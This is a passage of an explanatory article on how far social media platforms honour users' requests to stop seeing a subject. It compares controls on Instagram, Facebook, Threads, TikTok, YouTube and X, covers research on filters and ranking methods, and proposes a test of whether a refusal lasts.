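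Meta says that users' written instructions can change Facebook recommendations within the same session but, as Trattner notes, that it combines them with existing signals. A written refusal on Facebook is therefore one of several inputs to the recommendations.

On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people can make requests of the algorithm in a public post, using a feature called "Dear Algo". In July 2026 Meta was still considering it for Japan, according to ケータイ Watch's *3周年迎える短文SNS「Threads」、日本で利用時間2.3倍に 「Dear Algo」導入も検討* (2026). Threads weighs these requests too. A public post is also a poor way to refuse anything private, since a person who wants fewer posts about eating disorders has to say so publicly. In October, Threads changed its algorithm to give priority to users' preferences, according to a Bangla-language report by bdnews24 (2026). Priority may mean that requests are followed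 more often, but it is weaker than a promise to exclude something.

The table compares these controls with those on TikTok, YouTube and X:

| Service | Control | Does it bind the feed? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Your Algorithm | Partly: Meta keeps the edit, but a removed interest can still appear |
| Facebook | Your Algorithm | No, Meta weighs it with other signals |
| Threads | Public post to the algorithm | No, Threads weighs it |
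| TikTok | Manage Topics | No, it never eliminates a topic |
| TikTok | Keyword filters | Yes, for videos that match the word |
| YouTube | "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" | No, YouTube treats both as signals, though the second worked almost like a filter in tests |
| X | "Not interested" | No, it enters the score with a weight |
| X | Muted words and accounts | Yes |

The binding controls cover only words and accounts. To refuse a whole subject, people have to list every word they can think of or settle for a control that the platform treats as only one factor in deciding what to show them.

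Instagram also lets people reset their recommendations, but it then bases new ones on whatever they do next. This suits someone who wants a fresh start, but not someone who wants to remove one interest permanently and keep the rest.

### How Meta stores a removed interest

Guo and colleagues describe the system behind Your Algorithm, which Meta calls CLEAR. Suppose someone has watched videos about a friend's possible illness for two weeks. The system then works as follows:

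1. A language model reads a selection of the person's recent activity, chosen to cover many topics, and proposes interests in words, such as the name of the illness.
2. The software searches the person's history for videos that support each phrase, and drops any phrase with fewer than three.
3. It merges phrases that rest on the same videos, applies Meta's content policies, ranks what is left and shows the top entries.
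4. If the person removes the illness, Meta stores the removal separately from the model's own list. The model can propose the illness again, but the removal takes precedence.
5. When the person next opens the app, the recommender gathers candidate videos as usual, and a filter takes out those it has grouped under the removed interest.

The fourth step provides the suppression that Facebook lacked in 2021, when Joanna disabled her health interests and Facebook inferred new ones. The third step could also help, because if the same videos support "oncology" and "Intensive Care Unit", the software can identify the two as related for that user. Guo and colleagues describe using this to tidy the list, but don't mention using it to keep out interests related to one that the user has removed.

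The list also covers only part of the data the recommender uses. When Guo and colleagues compared people's past activity with the interests in their profiles, 54.4% of the activity matched at least one interest. The ordinary recommender can still learn from the rest, which has no label that a person could remove.

Users rated about 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate, so the usual problem is a few wrong entries. A control that removes one entry at a time suits this problem well, provided the removal works.

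To find out how to make removals more effective, Meta ran a randomised experiment on users who had suppressed an interest. One group had the existing filter. The other also had "similarity-aware demotion", which lowers the ranking of videos that resemble the suppressed interest but that the filter has not caught. Guo and colleagues measured the share of suppressed interests that still appeared in recommended videos:

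| Time after the refusal | Fewer suppressed interests reappearing than with the filter alone |
|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% |
| 7 days | 21.8% |
| 14 days | 15.3% |
| 28 days | 24.0% |

Encouragingly, the benefit lasted at least four weeks. But these are relative reductions, and Meta did not publish the absolute rate for either group. Compared with the filter alone, the extra step could have cut the share of suppressed interests that reappeared on the same day from 50% to 44%, or from 5% to 4.4%. Someone who has removed an illness from the list would consider the system broken at 44% but nearly perfect at 4.4%.

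The experiment shows that the existing filter let through some videos about suppressed interests, because otherwise the extra step would have had nothing to reduce. Meta can therefore keep a refusal on record permanently and still show some of the content it was meant to block. Some of these videos may have been borderline cases, such as a film trailer with a hospital scene, but if Instagram showed someone an obvious example of what they had removed, it overrode their refusal.

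Meta did publish an absolute rate for requests to see more of something. On the day people added new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Another experiment explains how. When Meta switched off all the parts of the system that promote requested interests, the share of new interests that got a video the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points:

- 13.7 points came from searching for extra candidates on the subject.
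- 11.1 came from reserving places near the top of the feed.
- 8.7 came from raising the scores of matching videos.

Changing the scores alone would thus have achieved about a quarter of the effect. Refusals probably have a similar weakness when a platform uses them only to change scores, because the ranker still has to choose from the candidates it receives.

### More likes, less viewing

Guo and colleagues also compared how people responded to videos matching their declared interests and to other recommendations in their feeds. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. For every negative tap, they used a "more like this" control 6.44 times on the matching videos and 2.95 times on the others. But they spent about 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds.

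A company that chose its ranking by viewing time alone would therefore have a reason to give people less of what they ask for, though one that also valued likes might not. If Instagram used the weights that X published in August 2026, 0.5 points for a like and 0.004 for each second of viewing, the extra likes would add 0.5 × 0.0165, or about 0.008 points per video. Two more seconds of viewing would add about the same, so a 10% loss of viewing would outweigh the likes only if people spent more than about 20 seconds on an average video.

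The comparison is only descriptive, because Meta did not randomly choose which videos counted as requested. Requested videos may be shorter. Some also come from interests a person has just declared, so the system has had little chance to learn which videos on the subject that person enjoys. The shorter viewing might disappear once the system has learned this.

These figures also do not measure how much a company loses by honouring a refusal. On Kuaishou, people watched the videos they flagged much as they watched the rest, so replacing those videos might reduce viewing very little. The loss would be greater for clips that people watch compulsively, and there a company guided by viewing time has the strongest reason to limit the effect of a refusal.

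### Filters that run in the browser

A browser extension can enforce a refusal without the platform's cooperation. Liu and colleagues interviewed people about the limits of "Not interested" buttons, then built an extension called DiscomfortFilter for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Users write rules in ordinary language or work them out in conversation with a chatbot. A language model checks each recommendation against the rules and hides any that match. The software may suggest a rule based on what someone clicks, but only the user can confirm, change or switch off a rule, so clicking on a refused subject does not cancel the refusal.

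In a trial, 24 people used the filter for a week. On average, it checked 1,093 recommendations per person and hid 124. Each participant then judged ten items the filter had hidden and ten it had shown. They agreed with the filter on 173 of the 240 hidden items (72%), and would have wanted it to hide 32 of the 240 it had shown.

From these judgements, Liu and colleagues calculate that the filter caught 84% of unwanted items (173 of 205). This is too generous, because participants judged equal numbers of hidden and shown items, while the filter had shown almost eight times as many as it hid. Applying the same error rates to an average week gives:

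unwanted items hidden: 124 × 173/240 ≈ 89

unwanted items shown: 969 × 32/240 ≈ 129

By this estimate, the filter caught 89 of 218 unwanted items, or about 41%. The estimate is rough because it rests on 20 judgements per person, but it suggests that the filter enforces refusals much less effectively than the published figure implies.

The filter may also have changed what Zhihu recommended. The share of recommendations that matched a typical rule declined over the five days after the user set it. Liu and colleagues think this happened because people could not click on what they did not see, so Zhihu had less evidence of interest. The study had no comparison group, and some of the subjects may have become less common on the site anyway. If the explanation is right, a strict filter hides the item and also helps the refusal last, because it prevents the accidental viewing that could bring the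 subject back.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested an extension for YouTube Shorts that asks people about their preferences while they scroll. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, Compass offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It then removes matching videos from the queue before they reach the screen. For subjects people want more of, it opens a background tab, searches for suitable videos, and simulates watching and liking them so that YouTube recommends more.

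Eight people used Compass over ten days, and seven used a simpler version with the same kinds of preferences on a separate settings page. Videos that people wanted more of made up 49.3% of what the Compass group watched and 20.3% of what the other group watched. Videos they wanted to avoid made up 6.5% in the Compass group and 19.0% in the other, but with so few people this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.082).

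Both versions filtered out avoided subjects, so the trial did not test whether filtering works. Some of the videos counted as avoided may also have been wrongly matched, because the researchers used a looser threshold to count matches than the extensions used to hide videos.

The clearest result was that people with Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, mostly by marking a video as a good or bad example, while the other group made only one refinement in total. One participant in that group forgot that the system existed. If people can state a refusal only on a settings page, it is likely to stay as vague as when they first wrote it.

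### Requests and limits inside the ranking

A platform can build stated preferences into its own system in several ways. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a written request to the usual ranking formula:

score = usual score + w × (how well the item fits the request)

A language model judges how well many sample items fit many sample requests. The researchers then train a smaller model to imitate those judgements, which makes the method fast enough to search a whole catalogue as well as reorder a short list.

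Whether a request holds depends on w, which sets how much the request counts relative to the person's past ratings. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues ranked films once by past ratings and once by the request, then used w to take a weighted average of the two ranks. Suppose someone who usually enjoys war films asks for none. Out of 1,000 films, a war film comes 1st by past ratings and 900th by the request, while a comedy comes 500th on both. With equal weights, the war film averages 450.5 and ranks above the comedy, which averages 500. With 99.5% of the weight on the request, the war film averages about 895.5 and ranks below the comedy.

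The researchers gave written requests a weight of 99.5% when they tested the method with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes with the requests and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. They rated their control at 5.4 out of 7 with requests and 4.4 with filters, and liked about the same share of films either way. People evidently enjoy a system that does almost exactly what they ask. The trial does not show how they would feel at a weight that a platform that depends on engagement might choose, or whether a request still affects recommendations a month later.

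*You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, the study of Kuaishou users, proposes a limit instead of a weight. A platform or user sets the largest acceptable share of unwanted videos, and the software drops low-scoring videos until the share stays below it. To find the right cut-off, the researchers use stored records of which videos people flagged. They look for the lowest score at which

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ limit

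Here n is the number of user records and R is the average share of the remaining videos that are flagged. With 999 records and a limit of 2%, R must be at most about 1.9%. The small margin allows for the chance that the next user is worse off than those in the records. This method is called conformal risk control.

Removing videos can leave a feed too short, so the software refills it with videos the person has already watched and not flagged. In tests on the Kuaishou records, this kept unwanted videos within the limit as long as the person had watched the refill videos for at least some time when they first saw them. Without that condition, unwanted videos exceeded the limit, because people sometimes flag a video only when they see it again.

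Anyone can check whether a 2% limit holds, which is an advantage over a button for seeing "less". But the limit holds only on average, so half of all users could see no unwanted videos while the other half see 4%. People who flag a lot also raise the cut-off for everyone else. A limit of zero was possible only by removing or replacing the entire feed. The method counts a video as unwanted only if someone flags it, and it limits unwanted videos as a whole rather than by subject, so it cannot guarantee that a particular person will stop seeing a particular subject.

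### The price of a strict refusal

Classification errors do more harm when refusals are stricter. The DiscomfortFilter trial implies that the filter hid about 35 items a week that the average participant would have been happy to see. One participant asked not to see anything about relationships between mothers-in-law and daughters-in-law, and the filter also hid content from a novel she liked. Because the software recorded what it had hidden and why, she was able to rewrite the rule to exempt fiction. With a weak signal like "Not interested", the same mistake would have affected her less, but she would have had no way to discover it.

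Precise rules take work to write and maintain. In a week, DiscomfortFilter's users exchanged an average of 35 messages with the chatbot, added about ten rules and revised rules about twelve times. Some found reviewing their rules tedious. Few people would do this for a feed they open to relax. Compass reduces the work to one tap at a time, although a tap conveys less than a written rule. In Mozilla's trial, a one-click button roughly doubled negative feedback.

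People may also discover less, depending on what replaces the missing items. Kuaishou's users would have received more repeats. In the Letterboxd trial, by contrast, people had already seen 5% of the films recommended with written requests, compared with 15% of those recommended with the filters alone. Compass did not significantly reduce the variety of videos people saw, but a trial of 15 people could detect only a large loss. Trattner wants platforms to tell people what will fill the space after a refusal, such as posts from followed accounts or generally popular items, and to leave alone the accounts people deliberately follow.

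These designs do not help people who never refuse anything. Barua and colleagues note that even on networks that let users build their own feeds, only a small fraction do. EU guidelines recommend that minors' feedback should have lasting effects, but this does not help a child who gives no feedback. Prompts inside the feed could reach some of these people, but they would also interrupt everyone else, and users who are asked too often will learn to dismiss the prompts.

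### A test of whether a refusal lasts

None of the trials described here isolated what happens when someone refuses a subject and then looks at it once, as when a man mutes gambling and later watches a gambling clip from a friend. Researchers could test this with copied accounts like those Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok.

The first step is to record exactly what the user has refused and for how long. In this example, he has refused recommended videos about betting, in the feed and in search suggestions, for 30 days. The refusal does not cover posts from accounts he follows or videos he searches for.

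The researchers then build up an account that has watched a good deal of betting, along with football and cooking, and make several copies for each of four groups. Two groups refuse betting on the first day and two do not. From then on, every account skips any betting video in its feed and watches the same amount of football and cooking. At the start of day 8, one refusing group and one non-refusing group open a betting clip from a link and watch it to the end. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

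| Group | Betting videos per 1,000, days 1–7 | Betting videos per 1,000, days 8–14 |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 60 | 50 |
| No refusal, then one clip | 60 | 65 |
| Refusal | 6 | 5 |
| Refusal, then one clip | 6 | 20 |

In the first week, the refusal reduced betting videos by 90% (1 − 6/60). In the second week, the reduction was still 90% (1 − 5/50) for accounts that had watched nothing, but it fell to 69% (1 − 20/65) for accounts that had watched the clip.

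A promise only to show less betting would have held throughout, but a promise to exclude betting for 30 days would have failed in the first week, and a single clip would then have made the failure four times as bad. A test with only the second and fourth groups would not have revealed this, because 20 looks low compared with 65.

The TikTok experiment had no group of accounts that refused and then watched nothing. If betting videos increased in such a group but held steady among accounts that never refused, the service would be dropping the refusal without any viewing to prompt it.

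People should review the remaining betting videos by hand to separate the obvious ones from those that software could reasonably miss. The researchers should also count the football videos, because if these fall by a third after the refusal, the filter is hiding much more than the man asked for. The test should continue past day 30, when betting may return, and be repeated every few months, since Meta says that the models and signals behind Facebook's recommendations change frequently.

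Meta could answer much of this without simulated accounts. It already records whether suppressed interests reappear over 28 days. It could publish the absolute rates, separated by whether people had watched something on the refused subject in the meantime.
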